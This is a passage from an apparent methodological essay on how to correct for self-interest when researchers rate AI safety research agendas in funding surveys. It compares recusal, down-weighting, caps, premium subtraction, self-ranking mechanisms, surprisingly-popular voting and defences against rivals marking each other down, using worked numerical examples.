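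In other words, leaving out self-ratings helps only if the premium is larger than the standard error of the measured gap between insiders and outsiders, which is also 0.33 for 12 insiders and 38 outsiders. A survey much too small to detect a premium is therefore also too small to benefit from leaving out self-ratings.

For the former colleagues, the same calculation on the remaining 38 raters gives a minimum premium of 0.40. For the 24 people with the same funder, it gives 0.46. When 24 of 30 raters share a bias, the mean contains most of it, so even a very noisy mean from the other six can be closer to the truth. But the case for removing the 24 is weak, because nobody has measured a premium for sharing a funder, and it could even be negative. Much of the bias would also cancel in a ranking if the same donor funds most of the items on the list.

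#### Items with three or four raters

One of the top-ranked areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey had only three importance ratings. If one of three ratings is a self-rating and the standard deviation is 1, removing the self-rating is justified only if the premium is above 1.22. The threshold is 1.15 with one self-rating out of four, and 1.0 with two out of four.

Suppose one of three raters works in the area and inflates its rating by 0.8. The mean has an expected squared error of 0.40 with the self-rating and 0.50 without it. Keeping the biased rating helps because a mean of only two ratings is so imprecise. Dropping it would also leave the area with too few ratings to be ranked. If all three raters worked in the area, dropping self-ratings would leave no ratings to average.

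Whether to remove self-ratings also depends on how much raters disagree. The 16 tractability ratings for detecting latent capabilities had a variance of 0.20, so if four of them were self-ratings, a premium above 0.26 would justify removing them. The seven importance ratings for feature and circuit analysis had a variance of 2.95, so if two were self-ratings, the premium would have to be above 1.4. These thresholds are rough because *v* should be the variance within each group, while the published variance also includes any gap between insiders and outsiders.

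### If insiders know more than outsiders

The formula assumes that raters make independent errors of similar size, and that the remaining raters have no bias. It also assumes that the premium is entirely bias, so insiders know no more than outsiders.

This matters little if insiders' extra knowledge only reduces the random errors in their ratings. Even if the 12 insiders made no random errors, the premium needed to justify removing them would rise only from 0.33 to 0.44.

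Leaving out self-ratings matters much more if insiders know something that outsiders have all missed. Suppose outsiders give the agenda 3.6 on average and insiders give it 4.4. If insiders gave 24% of the 50 ratings, the mean of all 50 is 3.79. If the agenda deserves 3.6, the outsider mean is correct. But if it deserves 4.0, because half of the 0.8 gap comes from good unpublished results, the full mean is 0.21 too low and the outsider mean is 0.4 too low.

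The full mean is closer to the true value if that value is above about 3.7, the halfway point between the two means. A smaller panel also has more random error, which lowers this threshold to 3.68. So if more than about a tenth of the gap is real knowledge, removing the self-ratings makes this result less accurate.

That standard is hard to meet. Li's NIH reviewers had real knowledge as well as bias, and inside knowledge probably explains at least a tenth of the gap for AI safety agendas. Honest selection is another reason to keep self-ratings, since the true value in the earlier toy case was exactly halfway between the self-ratings and the outsider ratings.

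A donor may care more about how agendas rank than about how far each agenda's mean rating is from its true value. If outsiders underestimate every agenda by about the same amount, dropping all the self-ratings can still give the right ranking. In the earlier table of agendas A and B, it puts B back in first place. But outsiders probably underestimate an obscure agenda with mostly unpublished results more than one whose results are widely read.

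The formula leaves out one advantage of removing self-ratings. Donors don't have to trust the organizer's estimate of the premium, and critics can't say that insiders voted for themselves. An organizer who wants this benefit should announce the rule for removing ratings before seeing any of them. Otherwise they could try several definitions of a stake and choose the one that produces the ranking they like.

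### Allies who stay on the panel

Removing self-ratings increases the influence of everyone else, including the insiders' friends. Suppose 15 of the 38 outsiders in the example are friends of the team who each add 0.4 to their rating. With all 50 raters, the friends add 0.12 to the mean and the insiders add 0.19. Without the insiders, the friends add 0.16. The total distortion falls by about half, but the rest is harder to see because every remaining rater is officially independent.

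A rule that covers only obvious ties also rewards applicants and organizations for building less obvious ones. An evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round listed ways for applicants to get more money. One was to associate with insiders without creating a clear conflict of interest.

The Gourmet Report shows how much a panel's make-up can still matter after self-ratings are excluded. *Appearance and Reality in the Philosophical Gourmet Report* (Bruya, 2015) found that in the 2011 edition, the number of evaluators from each department accounted for 61% of the variance in departments' scores. Eight departments accounted for about half of all votes. Bruya concluded that either the editors weren't really discounting self-ratings, or they had skewed the panel by having evaluators recommend other evaluators.

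The correlation alone doesn't prove favouritism, because good departments may have more philosophers whom an editor would want to consult. Bruya calls this defence circular, since it relies on the evaluators' scores to identify the best departments. Healy found that raters from high- and low-scoring departments agree on the order, which is some evidence against crude promotion of one's own kind of department. But that finding comes from an earlier edition and the same sort of panel. If nearly all the raters were trained in a few places and share a taste in philosophy, comparing them with each other won't reveal that shared taste.

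When an AI safety survey recruits by asking researchers to pass on the link, one circle of friends can outnumber the other respondents, even if the organizer deletes every self-rating.

### A different panel for every item

Recusal also changes who rates each item, which can change a ranking even when nobody favours their own work. Suppose the 12 people who work on agenda A rate every agenda half a point higher than others do. If the organizer removes their ratings of A but keeps their ratings of B, A loses 0.12 points relative to B.

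Differences in generosity are large enough to matter. In Healy's data, the median rater's average score was 2.98 out of 5 in the US, 3.35 in the UK, and 3.62 in Australia and New Zealand. Some of the variation may come from which departments people rated. The median rater in Australia and New Zealand rated only 47 departments, probably including a larger share of the top ones. The regression described earlier can adjust for such differences.

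The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to have twelve evaluators in its main 2026 round, six on the main track and three on each of two special tracks. In its reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the fund said that evaluators had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. If all twelve had done the minimum, each proposal would have received three opinions on average. One recusal could remove one of those three, quite possibly the opinion of the person who knew the most.

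### Which exclusions a survey can afford

The table below shows the smallest premium that would justify removing self-ratings, assuming they make up a quarter of an item's ratings, the standard deviation is 1 and the premium is entirely bias.

| Ratings of the item | Self-ratings removed | Standard error before and after | Smallest premium that justifies removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.50, 0.58 | 1.15 |
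| 8 | 2 | 0.35, 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25, 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.16, 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.16 |

With fewer than about eight ratings, an organizer should keep self-ratings unless there is good reason to expect a premium above 0.8. With about 40 to 50, an organizer can reasonably leave out ratings from people who currently work on the agenda, and this would improve the result if the premium were at least 0.35 and nearly all of it were bias. If the premium were 0.2, leaving them out would improve the result only with more than 130 ratings of the same item, which is more than AE Studio got from the whole field.

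Excluding former colleagues and friends is harder to justify. The closest measurement of their bias is the football coaches' bias towards other teams in their conference, which was less than 0.17 points on a five-point scale. If former colleagues made up a fifth of the raters and each added 0.17 points to their rating, an organizer would need more than 200 ratings before removing them helped. It makes more sense to record these ties and check whether raters who have them give different ratings.

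The field is too small to exclude everyone who shares a main funder. If this rule excluded the same fraction of people as in the example, an organizer would have to start with about 317 raters to keep 38. That is more than 40% of the estimated technical field, all rating the same agenda.

A narrower rule could cover only founders, chief executives and their partners. Dropping one such person's rating from a panel of ten raises the standard error from 0.32 to 0.33. If that person had inflated the rating by 0.8 points, dropping it would also remove a distortion of 0.08 points from the average. By the formula, keeping the rating is slightly better, but the difference is small enough that the organizer can reasonably drop it to reassure donors.

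## Keeping self-ratings and correcting for them

An organizer who needs the insiders' ratings can keep them but limit their influence. The four simplest ways to do this need only the ratings and a record of who has a stake in what, but they don't always rank the same agenda first.

An invented survey covers 20 agendas, including C, D and E. Raters are equally generous, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Each agenda's insiders all work at one organization. C's lab got most of its staff to answer, few of D's researchers answered, and few people of any kind rated E.

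| | Agenda C | Agenda D | Agenda E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 20, averaging 4.5 | 5, averaging 4.4 | 4, averaging 4.5 |
| Outsider ratings | 30, averaging 3.7 | 45, averaging 3.8 | 16, averaging 3.0 |
| Own share | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Mean of all ratings | 4.02 | 3.86 | 3.30 |

### Publishing both averages

The easiest option is to print self-ratings and outsider ratings in separate columns, with the number of raters for each. This requires no assumption about bias. A donor can see that C leads only because so many of its own researchers replied. The donor can also see that insiders on all three agendas gave their own agenda nearly the same rating, so self-ratings don't help much in choosing between them.

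The drawback is that donors have to decide how much to trust each column, and they usually know less about the premium than the organizer does. Many will probably just pick the column they like.

Split reporting can also expose individual raters. E has only four insiders, fewer than the minimum of five suggested earlier, so the organizer should publish a single score for it. Even publishing an overall mean next to a corrected score would reveal the insiders' average, because anyone who knows the formula and the number of raters can calculate it.

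### Counting each self-rating for less

The organizer can instead give every self-rating a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

weighted mean = (*w* × sum of self-ratings + sum of outsider ratings) / (*w* × number of self-ratings + number of outsider ratings)

A weight of 1 counts self-ratings fully and a weight of 0 removes them. At a weight of 0.5, C scores 3.90, D 3.83 and E 3.17. C stays ahead of D until the weight drops below about 0.26.

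Half is a round number with nothing much behind it. If the premium is entirely bias and outsiders have none, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

*w* = *v* / (*v* + *p*² × *m*)

where *v* is the variance of the ratings, *p* the premium and *m* the number of self-ratings. The number matters because insiders' random errors average out as more of them reply, while a bias they share doesn't. With a premium of 0.5, each of E's four insiders should count as half an outsider, but each of C's 20 should count as only a sixth. Half weight for everybody is therefore too lenient towards C. With the weights from the formula, D leads by 3.83 to 3.78.

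To use the formula, an organizer has to know how large the premium is and how much of it is bias, but can rarely determine either from surveys.

### Capping an organization's share

A fixed weight doesn't limit an organization's total influence. If a lab persuades 100 employees to answer, they still count as 50 people at half weight. A cap on the lab's share of the total weight limits its influence no matter how many employees answer.

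Times Higher Education, which publishes university rankings, uses such a cap in its yearly survey of academics. Respondents can nominate up to 15 universities for teaching and up to 15 for research. According to its *World University Rankings 2026 methodology* (2025), votes from a university's own staff can make up at most 10% of its total, and the company scales down any excess. Mark Caddow, a data scientist there, explains in *A vote for diversity* (2024) that the company doesn't mind academics voting for their own university if they think it is one of the best. The cap targets universities that tell their staff how to vote, and it has affected only a handful.

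If one organization's ratings exceed a cap of *k*, the capped mean is

*k* × the organization's mean + (1 − *k*) × everyone else's mean

With a 10% cap, C drops to 3.78 and E to 3.15. D's insiders are exactly 10% of its raters, so D keeps its 3.86 and ranks first. Even if insiders add 0.8 points, the cap keeps them from raising their agenda's mean by more than 0.08. Because insiders' share is now the same for all three agendas, a uniform premium no longer affects the order.

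The cap only works if people who share an interest also share an employer. If C's 20 insiders were spread evenly over four labs, each lab would have 10% of the ratings, the cap wouldn't apply, and C would stay at 4.02.

Separate organizations can also agree to rate each other highly. Ruth Pagell, who reviews university rankings, reports that a group of universities had been voting for one another in 2023. Times Higher Education now checks how many votes a university gets per voting institution, and scales them down if a few institutions supply too many. In its *World Reputation Rankings 2025* (2025), a fifth of the score also depends on how many countries and subjects a university's votes come from. Rewarding breadth of support in an AI safety survey would disadvantage a young agenda that only two or three labs have heard of.

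Capping every organization's share of the weight, whether or not it has a stake, requires a fairly large panel. If an item has eight raters from eight organizations, each organization has 12.5% of the weight, and no reweighting can bring all eight under a 10% cap.

### Subtracting the premium

The last of the four methods reverses the earlier formula for how self-ratings raise a mean:

corrected mean = mean of all ratings − (own share × premium)

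The organizer then has to choose which premium to subtract. The gap between insiders' and outsiders' mean ratings is 0.8 for C, 0.6 for D and 1.5 for E. Subtracting each agenda's own gap from its insiders' ratings leaves the agenda with its outsider mean, the same result as deleting the self-ratings.

Another choice is to subtract the same premium from every self-rating. If the average premium across all 20 agendas is 0.5, C scores 3.82, D 3.81 and E 3.20. C's insiders are keener on their agenda than insiders usually are, and this correction treats their extra enthusiasm as evidence in C's favour. That would be a mistake if C's staff exaggerate more than most.

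Partial pooling is a compromise between the two, which pulls each agenda's gap part of the way towards the average:

premium to subtract = average + *r* × (agenda's own gap − average)

*r* = *t*² / (*t*² + *e*²)

Here *t* is the standard deviation of the true premium across agendas, and *e* is the standard error of this agenda's gap. E's gap of 1.5 depends on ratings from only four insiders, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.6, so it should move a long way toward the average premium. With *t* at 0.3, the premium to subtract is 0.66 for C, 0.53 for D and 0.72 for E, and the corrected means are 3.76, 3.81 and 3.16.

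Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) explain the reasoning in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, using a programme for premature babies that ran at eight sites. An estimate based only on one site's children ignores the results from the other seven, which should count for more when the site's own result is less certain. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) offers a rule of thumb for when to use this approach, called partial pooling. If the estimates would hardly move, or would move nearly all the way to the average, a simpler method will do. In its data on 31 hospitals, they would have moved about 70% of the way, which suggested that partial pooling would work better than either extreme. The gaps for C, D and E move 48%, 71% and 78% of the way.

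Subtracting a noisy estimate of a bias can do more harm than leaving the bias in. *Slamming the sham* (Gelman and Vákár, 2019) reanalysed 38 experiments on whether magnetic fields affect calcium in chick brains. The original researchers had repeated each experiment with the magnet switched off and subtracted the result. The switched-off runs showed only noise, so the subtraction roughly doubled the variance of the estimates. The researchers then proposed physical explanations for why some frequencies seemed to have an effect and others didn't. Gelman and Vákár recommend pooling the bias estimates, so that the data determine how much to subtract.

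They add that the method needs either many experiments or good prior information. Twenty agendas might be enough to estimate how much premiums vary. With only three, the survey's organizer would have to take that estimate from another source.

Pooling also can't show that a premium is bias. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) makes the general point that assumptions about biases have to come from a study's design or from outside knowledge, no matter how closely the estimates agree. If half of the premium reflects what insiders really know, the organizer should subtract only the other half, which would put C back in front by 3.89 to 3.83.

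### Where the methods agree

| Method | Agenda C | Agenda D | Agenda E | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ratings | 4.02 | 3.86 | 3.30 | C |
| Outsiders only | 3.70 | 3.80 | 3.00 | D |
| Self-ratings at half weight | 3.90 | 3.83 | 3.17 | C |
| 10% cap | 3.78 | 3.86 | 3.15 | D |
| Same premium subtracted everywhere | 3.82 | 3.81 | 3.20 | C |
| Partly pooled premium subtracted | 3.76 | 3.81 | 3.16 | D |

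E is last in every row by at least half a point, so a donor can rely on that without knowing how biased insiders are. The order of C and D depends on the method, but they are never more than 0.16 apart, and with this many raters chance alone produces differences of about 0.2. A donor should therefore treat them as tied. If an organizer published only one row, the choice between C and D would look much clearer than it is.

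### Ranking only one's own work

All four methods start from how highly insiders rate their own agenda compared with other people's work. Insiders may be more reliable when they compare two pieces of their own work, because favoring one means ranking the other lower. Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, used this idea to build the isotonic mechanism for machine learning conferences, where many authors submit several papers at once.

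Authors rank their own papers from best to worst before they see any reviews. The organizers then change the reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit the author's order. If the review scores are *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, they look for adjusted scores *r*₁ to *r*ₙ that minimize

(*y*₁ − *r*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *r*₂)² + … + (*y*ₙ − *r*ₙ)²

while keeping the *r*s in the order the author gave.

*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which reviewers score one author's four papers 8, 7, 4 and 3. The author thinks the third paper is better than the second. Because the reviewers scored those two in the opposite order, each score is replaced by their average, and the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. The total stays at 22. Authors can move points between their own papers but can't add any, and an author who rates all four as equally good doesn't change the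 scores.

Su proved that honest ranking is an author's best strategy under certain conditions. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets them out. Roughly, the reviewers' errors must follow the same pattern for all of the author's papers, and each extra point must be worth at least as much to the author as the one before. A cutoff breaks the second condition. If the conference in the example accepted every paper with at least 5.5, the author would get three papers in instead of two by ranking the third above the second, even if the second were better. Wen and colleagues prove that when authors may nominate only one paper for an award, a much weaker condition is enough, namely that a higher score is no worse for them than a lower one.

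The organizers also can't safely ask authors for much more than a ranking of their own papers. Su's theoretical paper *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* shows that, among the methods it considers, only those based on comparing pairs of an author's papers can get honest answers.

#### The test at ICML

In January 2023, Su and his colleagues surveyed the 18,535 authors who had submitted papers to ICML, and 1,342 ranked their own papers, 2,592 submissions in total. Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so the researchers picked one review score at random for each paper, adjusted it to fit the authors' rankings, and checked how well the adjusted score predicted the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 19 to 23%, depending on how the researchers combined coauthors' rankings.

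This shows that authors can help predict what a larger group of reviewers would say, but those reviewers could all be wrong. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) therefore tracked citations to 1,527 of the papers for 16 months. Papers that authors had ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they had ranked last. Among accepted papers, the top-ranked averaged 27 citations and the bottom-ranked 14. Sorting the same authors' papers by final review score gave a smaller gap, 26 to 18. The result held after the researchers adjusted for self-citations and for how early each paper appeared online. But authors may promote their favourite paper harder, which could explain part of the difference.

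The bigger doubt is whether authors would be as honest if their rankings affected decisions. The conference had told them that the rankings wouldn't, and only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking if it did. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), a published comment on the experiment, warns that because conferences happen every year, authors could try out different rankings and learn which ones help their papers. In their 2026 *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues accept that authors may favour papers on which they are first author, and that senior researchers may favour those of students about to graduate.

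The researchers repeated the survey in 2024 and 2025, and ICML made limited use of the method in 2026. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the organizers flag papers whose adjusted and original scores are far apart. The senior reviewers in charge can then look again or recruit another reviewer, but they aren't told whether the authors thought the paper better or worse than the reviewers did. In May 2026 a randomized experiment on the effect of ranking length was under way at the conference, with results expected later that year.

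#### Ranking one's own agendas

An agenda survey would need people who work on at least two of the listed agendas, plus outsider ratings to adjust. In the invented survey, if someone who worked on both C and D ranked C first, the outsider means of 3.7 and 3.8 would both become 3.75. Someone who works only on debate has no second agenda to rank it against. At ICML, only 24% of authors had several papers, but 77% of papers had at least one such author, so this limitation affected only a minority of papers. A research director at a large lab may oversee several agendas, but a small nonprofit often has just one.

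Short rankings also help less. At ICML, the adjustment reduced squared error by about 15% for authors with two papers, and by more than half for the two authors who each ranked 17 papers. A donor who funds everything above some score also creates the kind of cutoff that rewards dishonesty. For example, a director could put the team that is about to run out of money at the top of the ranking.

The method seems better suited to a grant round in which each organization submits several projects. A funder could ask each organization to name its best project, the question that needs the fewest assumptions to get an honest answer. The answers would help the funder choose among an organization's projects, but they wouldn't show which organization does better work.

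### Answers that are more popular than expected

Most people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, so a majority vote gets it wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to find the right answer. Respondents say whether Philadelphia is the capital and predict how many others will say "yes". Those who say "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree, while the few who know it's Harrisburg expect to be outvoted because they know most people get it wrong. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, and the method selects "no" because it is "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people chose it than the group predicted.

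Prelec and colleagues tried this on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The method made 21% fewer errors than majority vote overall, 48% fewer on capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. It made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote on the items where they had recorded respondents' confidence. On the Philadelphia question, people who were wrong were about as confident as people who were right.

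In an agenda survey, the organizer could ask, "Given current evidence, would another $10 million reduce the risk from AI more if it went to C than to D?" and then, "What percentage of respondents will say C?" If 40% said C but respondents had predicted 30% on average, C would win, although most voted for D. That would be the right result if C's researchers had seen good unpublished results and knew that others hadn't.

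The method also partly corrects for self-interest, as long as respondents expect it. If they know that 40% of the panel works on C and predict that all of them will vote for it, those votes won't make C look surprisingly popular. But if 20 of C's researchers take part when everyone expected five, C will look surprisingly popular because of turnout alone.

It is also easy to manipulate. If C's 20 insiders all predicted that 0% of the 50 respondents would choose C, when they really expected 40%, the average prediction would fall by 16 percentage points and C could win without gaining any votes. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and answers that prove more common than predicted. But a survey's reward for a good score would be small compared with a grant. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) treats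 the original method as suited to people who don't vote strategically, and proposes a version for voters who care about the outcome.

Ranking a long list this way takes many questions. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that a direct extension of the method would require respondents to predict the share of votes for every possible order. Three agendas have six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million. Asking about pairs is more practical, though 20 agendas still make 190 pairs. An organizer could use the method only for a few close contests, such as the one between C and D.

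All of these tests used questions with known answers, but no one knows the correct rating for a research agenda. If no one in the field has the relevant evidence, the surprising popularity method can't supply it.

### Giving experts more weight

The people who know an agenda best are mostly the people who work on it, so giving their ratings more weight would mostly mean giving self-ratings more weight. If self-ratings in the invented survey counted double, C would rise to 4.16 and D to 3.91, and C's lead would grow from 0.16 to 0.25.

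Weighting responses by experience made little difference in Scott Alexander's grantmaking survey. But his respondents weren't rating their own agendas, so the weighting didn't automatically favor people with a stake in the results.

*Calibration with confidence* (2015) presents a method for panels in which nobody can assess everything. It estimates and corrects for how harsh each assessor is, and gives more weight to assessments made with more confidence. This would correct the scores of a researcher who overrates every agenda, but not those of one who overrates only their own. If researchers are also more confident about their own work, the weights would give their inflated self-ratings more influence.

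An organizer could give extra weight for expertise only to people who don't work on the agenda being rated, so that a former evaluations researcher who now works on something else counts for more than someone new to the subject. The organizer could also weight people by how accurately they have predicted experimental results, since accuracy is harder to fake than confidence, but few researchers have such a track record yet.

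### Recruiting raters from neighbouring fields

Computer security researchers, statisticians and experts in aircraft or nuclear plant safety know something about the problems AI safety researchers face, and most have no job or grant that depends on the ratings. They also greatly outnumber AI safety researchers. An organizer should still ask them about their stakes, because some will hope to move into the field or apply for its funding.

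Their ratings will probably be noisier. If the standard deviation of their errors is 1.5 points instead of 1, an organizer needs 2.25 times as many raters for the same precision, or 68 to replace C's 30 outsiders. That may be feasible.

More raters won't fix mistakes that they all make. In the art study by Prelec and colleagues, professionals and laypeople both leaned towards low prices, which was reasonable because most art is cheap. Professionals were better at telling valuable works from the rest, but the average professional still had only a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000. A majority of the professional panel got it right just 10% of the time, because the vote counted the same caution once for each person.

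People from neighbouring fields could be cautious about research agendas in the same way. Suppose their caution leaves their averages half as far from 3, the middle of the scale, as the averages of the better-informed outsiders. C would get 3.35, D 3.40 and E 3.00, which is the right order with smaller gaps. But if they had heard of C in the news and therefore gave it the same 3.7 as the better-informed outsiders, C would rank above D only because it was familiar.

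Briefing papers could reduce the difference. But if each agenda's own researchers write them, their enthusiasm affects the ratings again, and the agenda with the best writer has an advantage. Instead, the organizer could have a supporter and a sceptic write a page each, or give all the raters the same few published papers.

Outsiders may help more if they are asked narrower questions. A security researcher may be an excellent judge of whether a particular hacking test measures what it is supposed to, even if they can't say whether capability evaluations are a better use of $10 million than interpretability. A statistician can say whether an experiment supports its conclusion without knowing anything about AI takeover. Such answers provide a check on insiders' claims from people with no reason to flatter the insiders, though they won't rank the agendas. The organizer should publish them in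 a separate column, because averaging them with the other ratings would mix answers to different questions.

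## When raters mark down rivals

Deleting self-ratings stops an organization's staff from raising its own score, but they can still lower other organizations' scores, which is just as useful if a donor funds whoever ranks highest.

Suppose ten employees from each of organizations F, G and H rate all three organizations in a survey, and the organizer deletes the ratings they gave their own employer. Each organization's score is then the average rating from the other two staffs. Everyone thinks F deserves 3.8, G 4.0 and H 3.0.

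| What the staff do | F | G | H | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3.80 | 4.00 | 3.00 | G |
| F's staff give G 3.4 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.00 | F |
| F's and G's staff give each other 1.5 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 3.00 | H |

In the second row, F takes first place though its own score hasn't changed. In the third, H wins because the two better organizations have marked each other down.

Recusal makes marking down a rival a little more effective. If G's self-ratings counted, F's staff would supply a third of G's ratings, and lowering theirs by 0.6 would lower G's mean by 0.2. Without the self-ratings, F's staff supply half, and the same cut lowers the mean by 0.3.

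Neutral raters dilute the effect of marking down rivals. If 70 of them also took part and rated honestly, F's staff would have to cut G's rating by more than 1.8 points to overtake it. A long list of items also makes marking down a rival less useful, because raising F's score helps it against every competitor, while lowering G's helps it only against G.

The regression that adjusts for rater generosity corrects for the crudest form of marking down rivals. If F's staff take a point off every mark they give, the model treats them as harsh raters and adds the point back. But it can't undo a cut aimed only at G. If the organizer keeps self-ratings, marking down rivals also inflates the measured own-work premium. A premium of one point could mean that people rate their own work a point too high or their rivals' work a point too low.

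### Evidence from other competitions

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested how competition affects the marks people give each other. In a laboratory game, 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. In each round, they scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display. In one condition, each displayed picture earned its artist a fixed amount. In the competitive condition, the successful artists split the reward, so one artist's success could reduce another's earnings.

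In The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, Balietti explains that, under competition, some reviewers deliberately marked down pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own. *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024), a survey of research on groups whose members judge each other, reports that participants scored direct competitors about the same as other people when the reward was fixed. The lower marks therefore seem to come from the money, rather than from people with similar tastes choosing the same exhibition and being pickier about each other's work.

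Competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative. But reviewers agreed with each other less, and they rejected more of the pictures that people outside the game rated highly. Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 of these outside ratings.

Donors can create either condition. If a donor divides a fixed sum among the top three organizations, organizations become rivals, as in the competitive game. Funding every organization above a certain standard is closer to the fixed reward, because G's success doesn't reduce F's funding.

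People behave similarly when more is at stake. In one study that Olckers and Walsh describe, employees gave lower grades to colleagues competing for the same promotion and tended to inflate the grades of colleagues who weren't. In another, students stuffed and addressed envelopes, then counted each other's output and graded its quality. When a bonus depended on these reports, they undercounted a little but relied more on lowering the quality grades, which is less obvious than miscounting. Rating how promising an agenda is resembles grading quality more than counting envelopes, because it depends on judgment.

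Most people don't cheat as much as they could, though. Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024), in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, note that the envelope raters often undercounted, but only by a little. In their own experiment, groups of five competed to think of unusual uses for a piece of paper, then rated themselves and each other to determine a winner. If everyone had been entirely selfish, the ratings would have contained no useful information. Participants did cheat, but each step up in an objective quality ranking still raised a player's chance of winning by 9.5 percentage points, a large effect when the average chance is 20%.

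### Detecting strategic marks

An organizer who looks only for unusually low marks can miss a rater who lowers some marks and raises others to hide it. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) introduces a test for this kind of cheating in settings where people rank a few of their competitors' entries.

The test measures how much each rater's ranking helps the rater's own entry, compared with a random ranking of the same competitors. It adds this up over all raters, then repeats the calculation many times with the entries randomly reassigned to different raters. If raters are honest, their rankings should help their own entries no more than the randomly assigned ones. The test flags self-interested ranking if the real total is higher than about 95% of the reshuffled totals, which keeps the false alarm rate at 5% or less.

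To see how people cheat, Stelmakh and colleagues had 55 students play five rounds of a game in which each player had a value from 1 to 20 and ranked four others. They told the students to manipulate their rankings. In the first round, half of the strategies the researchers could classify simply reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96% put the competitors closest to the player at the bottom and the furthest at the top.

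The researchers then applied the test to groups of 20 raters. In the first four rounds, where students played against honest computer players, the test detected the cheating 57% to 100% of the time with the true ranking for comparison, but only 1% to 17% of the time without it. In the last round, where students played against each other, the test rarely worked with or without the true ranking. The researchers attribute this to an unlucky assignment of competitors to raters.

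Twenty raters can therefore be enough to detect cheating when nearly all of them cheat and the organizer already knows the correct ranking. A survey of AI safety agendas would probably have fewer cheats, and nobody knows the correct ranking of agendas. Rankings by neutral outsiders could be used instead, since the test still worked in simulations when the comparison ranking was fairly noisy. The test detects cheating by the group as a whole, so it can't identify individual cheats.

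A bigger obstacle is that the test assumes people's honest opinions are unrelated to their own work. That is mostly true of students grading each other's homework, but not of researchers who chose their agenda. Someone may work on evaluations because they think interpretability is hopeless. Their low mark for interpretability would be honest, but it would also help evaluations, so the test would count it as a sign of self-interest.

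### Low marks in AI safety surveys

None of the AI safety surveys discussed so far was designed to detect strategic marking, and none provides evidence of it. Olckers and Walsh list 16 empirical studies of people judging their competitors, on subjects from poverty relief to student grading, but none of them is about AI safety.

O'Brien and colleagues' survey gave respondents a good opportunity to mark down rivals. Anyone who worked on debate probably also rated the other ways to supervise AI systems, which are likely its closest competitors for money. The published averages limit how much marking down can have happened. Debate's ten importance ratings averaged 4.10, so at most two people can have given it a 1, but several could have given it a 3 when they thought it deserved a 4.

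The two or three low marks for feature and circuit analysis could have come from competitors trying to hurt it or from interpretability researchers who had lost faith in it. Honest raters also tend to give rival agendas lower marks, because researchers tend to work on the agendas they rate highly. In the earlier toy case, this effect lowered rivals' marks by a quarter of a point.

An organizer could separate strategic marks from honest ones by combining the art game with the earlier idea of telling random halves of respondents different things about the donors. Suppose two donors plan to use the survey. One will divide a fixed sum among the top three agendas, and the other will fund every agenda above a set standard. The organizer tells one half of the respondents that their ratings will go to the first donor, and the other half that their ratings will go to the second. If the first half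 rates its closest rivals lower than the second half does, competition for money is the likely cause.

This would take a large survey. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the organizer needs about 63 ratings of close rivals from each half for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. If each person gives one such rating, the survey needs 126 people, more than twice as many as answered O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Detecting a full-point difference would take only about 16 ratings from each half.

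### Removing the incentive

Organizers can also make strategic marking pointless by using an impartial rule, under which no rater can change the result for their own item. Deleting self-ratings makes a rule impartial if the result is a score, since F's score then depends only on other people's marks, but not if the result is a rank, because F's rank also depends on G's score, which F can lower.

The best-known impartial rule for choosing a fixed number of winners is the partition method:

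1. Divide the organizations into groups at random, before anyone submits a rating.
2. Decide how many winners to choose from each group.
3. Ask each organization's staff to rate only organizations in the other groups.
4. Choose the organizations with the highest ratings in each group.

Suppose a donor wants to fund two of six organizations, and the draw puts F, G and H in one group and J, K and L in the other. The staff of J, K and L choose one winner from the first group, and the staff of F, G and H choose one from the second. F's staff can no longer hurt G. They can still give J an unfairly low mark, but this helps only K or L, not F.

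The drawback is that the two best organizations may be in the same group, in which case one of them has to lose. With six organizations in two groups of three, this happens 40% of the time. The method also leaves out what F's staff know about G and H.

### What impartial rules can't guarantee

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies groups whose members nominate each other and must choose a fixed number of winners from among themselves. It proves that no impartial rule that avoids chance can guarantee that the winners received even a small fraction of the nominations that went to the most popular members.

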